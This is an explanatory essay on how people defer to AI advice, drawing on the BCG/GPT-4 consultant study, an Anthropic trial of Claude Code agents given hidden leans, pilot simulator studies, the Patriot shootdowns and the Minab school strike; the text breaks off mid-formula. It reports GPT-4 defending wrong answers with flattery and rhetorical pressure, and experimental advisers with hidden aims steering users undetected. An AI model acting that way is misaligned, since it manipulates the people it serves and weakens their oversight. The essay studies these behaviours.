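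The researchers designed the brand case so that just pasting it into GPT-4 would produce the wrong answer. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interview notes changed the answer. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), GPT-4 handled the figures correctly but missed the clue in the interviews, and consultants tended to follow its advice and choose the wrong brand.

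| Brand case | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the memo, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

Across the two AI groups, 65% of the consultants chose the right brand, 19 percentage points fewer than in the group without AI. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so access to GPT-4 very likely caused the difference. The consultants with prompt training finished fastest, wrote the most coherent memos and were wrong most often, although chance could explain the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups (p = 0.08).

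The coherence scores measured only how clear, persuasive and well argued each memo was, and the graders did not know which brand was right. Wrong memos written with GPT-4 scored about 7, compared with about 6 for correct memos written without it. A chief executive who judged the recommendations by the quality of the argument would often have preferred the wrong one.

Among the consultants with GPT-4, centaurs were the most accurate. Centaurs and cyborgs were about equally persuasive, and self-automators were less so. Candelon and colleagues don't give percentages for each type, but the average accuracy of 65% allows a rough estimate. Cyborgs and self-automators made up 86% of these consultants. Even if every centaur was right, the other two types together must have been right about 60% of the time. Their combined accuracy must also have been below 65%, because centaurs did better than both.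 They were therefore right 19 to 25 percentage points less often than people who had no AI. The ranking of the three types doesn't show whether centaurs were more accurate than the people without AI.

The ranking also depends heavily on the choice of case. The researchers picked a task on which they expected GPT-4's advice to be wrong, which favours the people who follow the least of it. Candelon and colleagues classified only consultants who worked on the brand case. On the shoe tasks, where GPT-4 improved the work, a centaur's restraint might have been a disadvantage.

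### Asking GPT-4 to check its own answer

Cyborgs often asked GPT-4 to check its work, as a careful user might. Candelon and colleagues report that GPT-4's confident justifications of wrong answers sometimes convinced them. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a companion study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output on the same kind of case. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the tactics in the replies.

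GPT-4's replies escalated in three steps. When a consultant first questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics and analysis to support it. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further challenges, they used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and suggested that the consultant had provided no financial data. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the amount of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own expert judgment.

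Asking GPT-4 to justify its answer fails as a check because it is not independent. GPT-4 had missed the clue in the interview notes, and the request did not point it there. A consultant who had also missed the clue then received a longer argument for the same wrong brand, with more figures but no new reason to believe it. Doing the calculation in Excel, as the centaur did, at least checks the arithmetic separately, but checking the conclusion would have required rereading the interview notes.

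*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) links these findings to the same 244 consultants. If the 72 were the only ones who tried to validate an answer, about 70% never tried, including at least half of the cyborgs. Failing to check may therefore have done more damage than checking badly. To show that challenging GPT-4 made decisions worse, the researchers would need to compare the challengers' accuracy with that of similar consultants who did not challenge it.

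The case probably has a correct answer, because 84.5% of the consultants who worked without AI chose the same one of three brands, which would be surprising unless the evidence favoured it. The education writer Downes doubts that there is a correct answer, and says that he too might defend his approach against an expert's judgment. His doubt is fair for many business cases.

Downes's other objection, that the study used a model from 2023, is stronger. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) found a trend towards sycophancy in the newer models of its time, which gave way when users challenged them. That would change the risk, but challenging a model would still not be a much better way to check its answers, because a user learns little from seeing it back down if it abandons right answers as easily as wrong ones.

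### Effects on skill

Candelon and colleagues also argue that the workflow affects what people learn. In their account, centaurs deepened their knowledge of business by asking about industries and methods. Cyborgs learned how to work with AI, such as how to phrase requests and when to push back, and kept their business knowledge without adding much to it. Self-automators gained neither kind of skill.

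The published accounts support this with the consultants' questions and follow-up interviews, and mention no test of skill before and after. People with GPT-4 also spent only about half an hour on the case on average. A consultant can learn a growth formula in that time, but probably learns little by pasting everything into one prompt. Candelon and colleagues also warn that companies may be weakening their own expertise, but this is a prediction about months or years of delegation, which a single session cannot test.

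Other evidence gives the warning some support. In *Skill Development, Maintenance, Erosion, and Revaluation*, a study of how knowledge workers experience generative AI, participants who saw little change in their skills often described using it selectively and critically. Others felt less able to do tasks without it. These findings rest on people's impressions of their own abilities. Padmakumar and colleagues' recordings of freelance developers provide firmer evidence on a narrower point. Heavier offloading usually, but not always, came with a weaker understanding of the finished program.

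### Whether the workflow caused the accuracy

The researchers randomly assigned access to GPT-4, but the consultants chose how to use it. Good analysts may have needed less help with the analysis and so worked as centaurs. They might have found the right brand with any workflow.

Self-knowledge could have the same effect. Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers with well-calibrated beliefs about their own ability make better use of AI. A calibrated person who feels 90% sure is right 90% of the time. Such a person knows which parts of a case to keep and which to hand to the AI, so their workflow would look like a centaur's.

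In the larger experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimate that consultants who solved the first case, without AI, were about 11 percentage points more likely to solve the brand case. They also estimate that consultants who had been at BCG for a year or less were about 12 points less likely to solve it than those who had been there longer. If the centaurs were more able or more experienced than the others, that would explain some of their lead. Comparing the types after adjusting for performance on the first case would help to check this, though it could not remove every difference between them.

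Some consultants may also have chosen their workflow because they had already found the answer. A consultant who noticed the clue in the interview notes early would have had good reason to distrust GPT-4's analysis and use the model only for small jobs.

The study also included only about 34 centaurs. If 80% of them were right, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way. Candelon and colleagues recommend encouraging people to work like centaurs when accuracy matters most. That is reasonable advice for tasks the AI often gets wrong, but testing it firmly would require assigning consultants to workflows at random and checking whether those told to work as centaurs do better.

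The share of consultants in each type is also uncertain. Candelon and colleagues say that the consultants sorted themselves naturally, without being given different instructions about how to work with the AI. But if the 244 consultants are the two AI groups in the larger experiment, 125 of them had seen videos and documents on how to use GPT-4 effectively, and that training may have changed which workflow some of them used.

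Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, told Walsh that 27% may understate how common self-automation is, because the consultants were diligent and knew that researchers were watching. They also had a reason to try hard, since BCG recognised good performance in ways that could affect bonuses. But no real client would suffer from a bad recommendation, which may have made delegation more tempting than in ordinary work.

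Each consultant's type also comes from a single case. *Interesting reads this week* (2026), from the newsletter On EdTech, notes that the categories are not rigid and the sample is narrow. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard suggests that the most valuable professionals may be those who switch between workflows. If people do switch, the types are a better description of how someone handled a task than of the person.

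### Stronger models

GPT-4 is now an old model, and current ones may well solve the brand case from a single prompt. Dell'Acqua and colleagues use "jagged technological frontier" to mean the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps people and tasks where it makes their work worse. They note that a task may cross this boundary when a new model appears.

A more accurate model could change which workflow is best. A self-automator who submits whatever the model recommends is exactly as accurate as the model. Consultants without AI solved the brand case 84.5% of the time, so if a model did better than that, handing it the case would be more accurate, on average, than working alone. Centaurs could then lose their lead, because they would still be doing the analysis that the model does better.

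No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a newer model. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a related test in which AI agents attempted freelance jobs. On simpler jobs, one round of expert feedback raised the completion rate of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 19.6% to 33.5%, and that of Anthropic's Claude from 39.8% to 51.2%. The test did not compare workflows, and developers have since released stronger models. But it shows that expert feedback can still help considerably when a model newer than GPT-4 often fails.

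As models improve, consultants also have to relearn which tasks AI does well. Someone who learned in 2023 not to trust an AI's reading of interview notes may now be rejecting good advice. But if a new model solves that case, a consultant may trust it with a harder one that it gets wrong.

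## Data analysts working with an AI agent

The consultants' business case had one right brand, so researchers could count how many people chose it. Many professional choices have no single right answer. An analyst measuring farm productivity can defend several different measures, so an AI's recommendation to use one of them is neither right nor wrong.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested how far analysts defer to an AI agent on choices like this. An agent is an AI system that gives advice and also does some of the work itself, such as writing and running code. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) says people usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which developed the agent in the trial, published the results in October 2026.

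The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, which means using data to estimate what effect something had. Each acted as lead analyst for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to join. The cooperative's board had to decide whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%, according to the Chinese news report *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026). Participants analysed the cooperative's data with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then submitted an estimate of the gain, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

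The task involved five decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces a diagram that lists them:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Comparison method | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Farms covered | Full membership | Enrolled farms only |
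| Weighting | By production | Each farm equally |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the others changed. Levels adjustment compares how productive the two groups are, after allowing for other differences between them.

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would lean towards. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had a hidden instruction to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant suspected that the agent's position had been set in advance.

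The executives in the other study all received the same recommendation to invest, so that study could not compare the effects of opposite recommendations. Here, coin flips decided the leans, and analysts with opposite leans did the same task with the same data, so a consistent difference in their choices must come from the lean.

### Yield per hectare or yield per dollar

Suppose the advisory service raised yield per hectare by 5%, which is above the board's threshold, but farms spent 4% more on fertiliser and labour to achieve this. Yield per dollar of operating cost would then have risen by only about 1% (1.05 ÷ 1.04), well below the threshold. An analyst who chose yield per hectare as the measure would probably recommend extending the service, and one who chose yield per dollar would probably recommend ending it.

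These invented figures show how two analysts could reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake. Yield per hectare makes sense if land is scarce, and yield per dollar makes sense if money is. The board could decide which matters more to the cooperative, but the analysts can't determine that from the data.

An agent can use true statements to favour either option. It can support yield per hectare by pointing out that farms cannot easily add land, or oppose it by pointing out that a bigger harvest is no use to a farm that loses money on it. KIberblick reports that the agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, and traces its influence to "making the case for only one option".

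### How often analysts followed the agent

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86% of the time. Analysts who ignored the agent would have matched it 50% of the time, because the agent's preference was assigned at random. On average, 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and 14% did when the agent opposed it, a difference of 72 percentage points. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the agent's preference determined about 72% of these choices, and in the other 28% the analyst would have chosen the same option either way.

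The sample was small, but chance is very unlikely to produce an effect this large (p < 0.001). The effect may be smaller in ordinary work. The client was fictional and the data were synthetic, so no farm would lose its advisory service because of a careless choice. Participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. Someone who had worked with farms for years might have firmer views on how to measure a harvest.

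In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one, which probably gave it an advantage. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974: people's later judgments shift towards the first figure or proposal they encounter. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

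Analysts also gave up views they had already stated. When the agent disagreed with a participant's stated view, the participant switched 60% of the time, compared with an implied rate of about 7% when it agreed (a difference of 53 percentage points). The 60% may come from only about two dozen cases. If participants stated a view first in the remaining 23% of the 200 decisions, they did so in 46, and the coin flips would have made the agent disagree in about half of those.

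Even so, the 53-point effect is smaller than the 72-point effect for all decisions. Stating a view first may give some protection, as it seemed to in the image-classification experiment by Tejeda and colleagues. But people who state a view first may simply have stronger views.

### The effect on the final recommendation

The agent's lean had less direct influence on whether analysts recommended extending or ending the service. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend an option when the agent favoured it, but this could be chance (p = 0.069). The result is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of about 35 points. An agent's lean also seemed to make analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

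One would expect a smaller direct effect, because by this stage analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's threshold. But that estimate depended on the four earlier choices, which the agent had strongly influenced. Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

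The 82% comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs more caution than the main result. Four coin flips have sixteen possible outcomes, so there were only about three analysts per outcome. A prediction fitted to so few people can look more accurate than it would be for new analysts.

The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from picking the analysis that gives the most striking result. The delay matters little for a 72-point effect. For the final recommendation, they kept to the plan and reported that the direct effect was not significant.

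If the indirect effect is real, whoever writes an agent's instructions could influence a recommendation without the agent ever mentioning it, just by having the agent make honest arguments about weighting and measurement. KIberblick points out that a reviewer who looks only for errors would miss this, because none of the choices is an error.

### Speed, serious errors and experience

The agent also seems to have made the work faster and more reliable. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

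The comparison between analysts with and without an agent is weaker than the one between analysts whose agents argued for different conclusions. Coin flips determined what the agent argued for but not who had one, so differences between the two groups of analysts could explain part of the gap. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and has an interest in a result that makes it look useful, though the finding that analysts defer to it so readily is less convenient for the company.

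If both findings hold, a firm that monitored only speed and errors would see a clear improvement. It would not see that the agent was now making most of the choices its analysts used to make.

Research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce deference. However, the trial had only 50 participants and could easily have missed a moderate difference. For example, comparing the more experienced half with the less experienced half leaves only 25 people in each group.

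Expertise seemed to matter in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026), a study of 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an AI agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Participants who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less of the test.

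The two results are compatible, although both samples were small. Experts can recognise and reject an invalid method. When both methods are valid, their expertise gives them no reason to object, and they may find the agent's argument convincing because it is sound.

### When neither option is wrong

When an agent recommends one of two defensible options, an analyst does not overrely by accepting the advice, because it is not wrong, or underrely by rejecting it. The formula for joint accuracy does not apply in this case either.

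Herdağdelen and colleagues instead measure deference by how much people's choices change when the advice changes. The study that gave pension savers randomly chosen recommendations used the same method. This method doesn't require a known right answer, but it cannot show whether deferring did harm.

The harm may appear only when many people use the same model. The researchers assigned the agent's leans by coin flip, which spread them evenly, so the analysts' reports still differed from one another. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, as in ordinary use, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

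If many analysts used this agent and each independently followed its preference on 86% of choices, about 55% would make the same four analytical choices (0.86⁴). If analysts split evenly on every choice, only about 6% would make any particular set of four. A board that commissioned several reports might treat their agreement as confirmation, even though the reports mostly repeated one model's preferences. IT之家 reports that the researchers warned of this kind of false consensus and of its effect on the independence of AI safety reviews.

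The calculation probably overstates the change. Analysts who work without AI may not split evenly, since many learned the same methods in similar courses. An agent that isn't told to take a side may also argue less firmly for one.

Deferring to the agent can be reasonable for an individual analyst. If two options are equally good, there is little point in spending an hour choosing between them. The participants were also new to farming, and may have judged correctly that they had no better basis for a decision than the agent's suggestion.

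But two defensible options may still lead to different outcomes for the client. In the example above, one measure leads to extending the service and the other to ending it. An analyst who reports only the measure the agent preferred decides for the board without telling it there was a decision to make. Reporting both results would avoid this, whichever one the analyst put first. Similarly, before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain his choices and how alternatives might change the conclusions.

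Deferring is also safe only when both options are defensible, which an analyst cannot know without considering the alternative. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting worse options. The 233 participants faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling an argument with a friend. The advisers with a hidden aim raised the odds of preferring a worse option roughly five- to eightfold.

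Most participants did not seem to notice that an adviser was misaligned. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% called one kind of misaligned adviser helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser. The misaligned advisers could promote a product that did not exist, whereas the analysts' agent had to stay honest. But the experiment suggests that people are ready to follow an AI even when the options are not equally good.

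### Whose decision it felt like

After the task, participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but they remembered less accurately where those decisions came from. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

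The 15% is weaker evidence of unawareness than it may seem. People asked why they chose yield per hectare normally give a reason without saying who suggested it. Some participants might also have used the same arguments without the agent, because practitioners already know the standard case for each method, though this is less likely to explain the near-verbatim answers. Almost half of the participants also did not claim the recommendation as mainly theirs.

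Still, these results make self-description a poor way to sort people into types. An analyst who sees the recommendation as their own would probably say they weigh the AI's advice against their own view, like the executives classed as interactors, but they might choose as a delegator does. Their confidence would not reveal the difference, because participants who always followed the agent were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

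As in the study of executives, recorded choices don't show whether people found the advice convincing or just went along with it. Here, both groups might also give the same reasons afterwards.

People misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes a study in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, yet the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own professional judgment.

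Records of a conversation can mislead an observer in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI classifier to attribute each decision in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions to the user or to Claude. The classifier credited users with about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, and 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out.

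Choosing between yield per hectare and yield per dollar is a planning decision. If an analyst tells the agent to use yield per hectare, a classifier may attribute that decision to the analyst, even if the agent argued for the measure a few messages earlier and would have persuaded the analyst to use the other just as easily. Sorting consultants into centaurs and cyborgs has the same weakness, because it depends on judging who selected the work.

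## Pilots and military staff deciding under time pressure

The data analysts typically spent about an hour working with their agent and could have used some of that time to examine the alternative. An airline pilot with a sick passenger has minutes, and an air-defence crew may have less than one. Even someone inclined to question a recommendation may not have time to do so.

### Choosing a diversion airport

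A diversion is a landing at an airport other than the planned destination, for example after a technical failure. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots from four German airlines to make diversion decisions in a flight simulator. Each pilot worked alone with one of four versions of a support system on a tablet. All four listed nearby airports in a table with their weather, runways and flying time.

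| Version | During normal flight | In an emergency | Overrelied in the Hamburg scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | The table, without AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The table ranked by the AI, with up to three airports recommended | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency, no recommendation | 4 of 8 |
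| Combined | The table, with possible problems highlighted | Up to three airports recommended | 3 of 8 |

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, but it weighed so many criteria that a pilot could not easily see why it ranked an airport first.

Every pilot faced the same three scenarios. In the first, an engine failed on the climb out of Geneva, and the system recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommended Casablanca. In the third, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended Hanover.

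Hanover is the usual alternative to Hamburg, but every other flight bound for Hamburg would also need somewhere to land. Hanover filled up in the real event behind the scenario. The system did not account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. The researchers counted a pilot as overrelying if the pilot chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

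Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations did so, compared with one of the eight without AI. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in that direction about 2% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues compared three AI versions with the baseline, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correcting for three comparisons. The groups are also too small to show that the combined version was safer than recommendations alone.

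Highlights could mislead pilots too. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. The eight pilots without AI barely mentioned the wet runway, and seven of them chose Berlin.

### Which strategies can catch a wrong recommendation

Zhang and colleagues identified three ways pilots used the recommendations. The 16 pilots who saw recommendations made 48 decisions in total. In at least 12, a pilot decided first and treated the recommendation as confirmation. In at least five, a pilot adjusted the system's criteria to see how the recommendation changed. In at least three, a pilot chose the recommended airport after finding fault with their own options. The true numbers may be higher because the researchers relied on what pilots said aloud.

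Deciding before looking at the recommendation gives the best chance of catching an error. If the pilot has chosen Berlin and the tablet recommends Hanover, the disagreement is a reason to look again. Of the eight pilots with recommendations only, three ignored them at first and thought for themselves. Two of those three were the only pilots in the group to think of the traffic. However, a pilot who had already picked Hanover out of habit would see the same recommendation on the tablet and feel more certain. As with the consultants who missed the same clue as GPT-4, agreement is reassuring only if the pilot and the tablet are unlikely to make the same mistake.

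Taking the recommendation as a fallback is riskier, because the pilot has looked for problems with their own options but may not have looked as hard for problems with the recommended one. In the Hamburg scenario, the only one where pilots used this strategy, the screen showed Berlin's wet runway in red but did not show Hanover's congestion. The strategy catches an error only if the pilot examines the recommended airport as critically as the ones they rejected.

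Pilots can adjust the criteria to correct a recommendation based on unsuitable ones, such as a limit that is stricter than the emergency requires. But some pilots relaxed criteria until the system recommended the airport they already preferred, then took the result as confirmation, although it largely reflected their own view. No adjustment could have revealed the traffic problem, because traffic was not among the criteria. One pilot could not get the system to recommend the airport he preferred, and this was more useful to him than agreement would have been because it prompted him to think further.

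### What time pressure did to the pilots

Pilots overrelied in the Hamburg scenario, the only one with no time pressure, so hurry does not explain it. They compared airports at length whichever version they had, and their decision times did not differ significantly between versions.

The heart attack was the most urgent scenario, and most pilots with AI support considered only the first airport in the table. All 24 pilots with AI support chose Casablanca, as did seven of the eight without it. Fourteen pilots said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. The recommendation therefore seems to have been acceptable and to have made little difference to the choice. The experiment never combined severe time pressure with a clearly bad recommendation, so it cannot show how often pilots in a hurry would notice one.

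It does show that checking a recommendation takes time. Pilots given only recommendations were not faster than those given continuous support. In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.07). Many of them had already picked Casablanca during the normal flight in case of an urgent emergency, so they only had to see whether the recommendation matched. Pilots who first saw the system in the emergency had to start by checking its suggestion.

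Preparation helped less when something interrupted it or when pilots had prepared for a different problem. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft kept flying, and they then had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly planned for an emergency that required a quick landing, not for a closed destination.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh, 2023), people also benefited from learning about the situation before seeing the AI's advice. Online participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars, and in one phase the AI's assessment of the landing was right only 60% of the time. Those who first received information about conditions such as dust storms were better at recognising where the AI went wrong. No participants had a time limit,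 so the result supports giving people context early rather than during a rush.

The experiment may overstate how often a full crew would rely too much on the AI, because the simulator had one pilot and airliners normally have two. A second pilot who reaches an independent answer could notice the traffic at Hanover if the first missed it. One participant explained that a captain should avoid naming a preferred airport first, because the first officer will tend to agree.

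### The Patriot shootdowns in 2003

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft: a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot. The Patriot used rules rather than machine learning, but its crews, like other users of automated advice, had to decide whether to believe its output.

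According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. They believed a missile was coming towards them and had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

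The inquiry found several causes outside the crew's control. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world rather than those Iraq was likely to have. The crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The battery was also operating alone, without the wider picture of the airspace, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

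The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. Overriding the system would have meant holding fire a little longer. But if the warning had been right, that delay could have killed the crew, so firing was not obviously careless given what they knew.

In 2005 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance throughout the war. It described the operating protocol as largely automatic and found that operators had been taught to trust the software. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

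With these numbers, even a rare error is dangerous. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, there would have been about eight false alarms and nine real missiles, so a crew that trusted every alarm would have been wrong nearly half the time. The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

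The loss of the F/A-18 shows how an operating mode can remove the human decision to fire. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes how the system reported a ballistic missile and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. Because the system was set to fire automatically, it launched as soon as the launchers were available. On this account, nobody made a separate decision to fire, so a sceptical operator would have had no recommendation to reject.

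Commanders and designers had chosen the automatic protocol, the broad criteria and the training, so the Patriot crews should not be classified as people who delegate. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the case looks at least as much like abuse by those who set up the automation as misuse by those who operated it.

### Knowledge of AI and aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people treat automated advice on a similar task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an initial answer. Some then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answers.

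People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Whether participants switched also depended on the difficulty of the task, their self-confidence and how the adviser was described.

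The size and spread of the sample make the pattern more credible than one from a single country, but the participants were members of the public. Few would have had training comparable to a Patriot operator's, and no lives depended on whether they identified an aircraft correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also could not randomly assign how much participants knew about AI. People who know more about AI may differ in other ways, such as education or interest in technology, that affect how they respond to its advice.

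If knowledge causes the difference, the same person could move from aversion to overreliance as they learn about AI, and a short introductory course might make some users worse. The consultants' prompt training may have had that effect. For air-defence crews, what the training covers may matter more, because a crew can learn a lot about operating a system without ever practising how to recognise its false alarms.

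### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT.

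US forces were using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, drone footage and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. The Pentagon has not published the findings of its investigation, so most of what is known about the causes comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the press.

The accounts agree most clearly that the intelligence was out of date. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to a legal analysis in Just Security. KEYT reports that the military believed the site was a naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on LA Times reporting, says the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

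Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026) reports that three people told CNN senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the target list was years old and needed rechecking. Two of the three people said commanders ignored the messages because they did not want to delay the target lists significantly. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the messages were alerts in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets.

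AI's role is less certain. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they blamed on the kind of human mistake common in war. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not create targets directly.

By September, however, officials involved in the Pentagon's review had told Bloomberg that overreliance on Palantir's system was one of a series of preventable failures (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*). IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) lists cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm as another. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human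 Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*).

The September accounts probably deserve more weight than the March ones, because the officials had seen months of investigation. But the accounts are still anonymous, second-hand summaries of an unpublished document. Officials may prefer to blame software rather than commanders, and Palantir has an interest in the opposite conclusion.

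The claims may also be compatible. If the database wrongly listed the building as part of a naval base, Maven could have processed the record as designed and still recommended the school as a target. An analyst using the same record without AI might have made the same recommendation. To show that the staff relied too much on AI, investigators would have to establish what the staff saw, how they checked it and what they would have done without the system.

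The investigation seems to have been well advanced for some time. KEYT reports that investigators submitted their findings to US Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures going back years. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites an October Bloomberg report that the review had been almost finished for months, but that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would stay unpublished until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the review.

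None of this is enough to classify the people involved by how they respond to AI advice. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but a person's approval does not show whether they weighed the evidence or simply accepted an entry on a list. If the press accounts are right, staff also accepted a target that one military system recommended, while commanders disregarded alerts in another system, or perhaps in the same one. These responses fit a wish to keep to the schedule better than a consistent attitude to machines, because following the recommendation helped keep to the schedule and heeding the alerts would not have.

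### How speed and volume limit overrides

O'Connor reports that, with Maven's help, the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of about one every 86 seconds. Staff could have spent longer than that reviewing each target, because many people could work in parallel and some targets had been prepared before the war. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

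Simple arithmetic shows why. Let f be the share of recommendations that someone has time to check, and d the share of wrong ones that a check catches. If unchecked recommendations go ahead, the share of wrong recommendations that people follow is:

b = 1 − f·d

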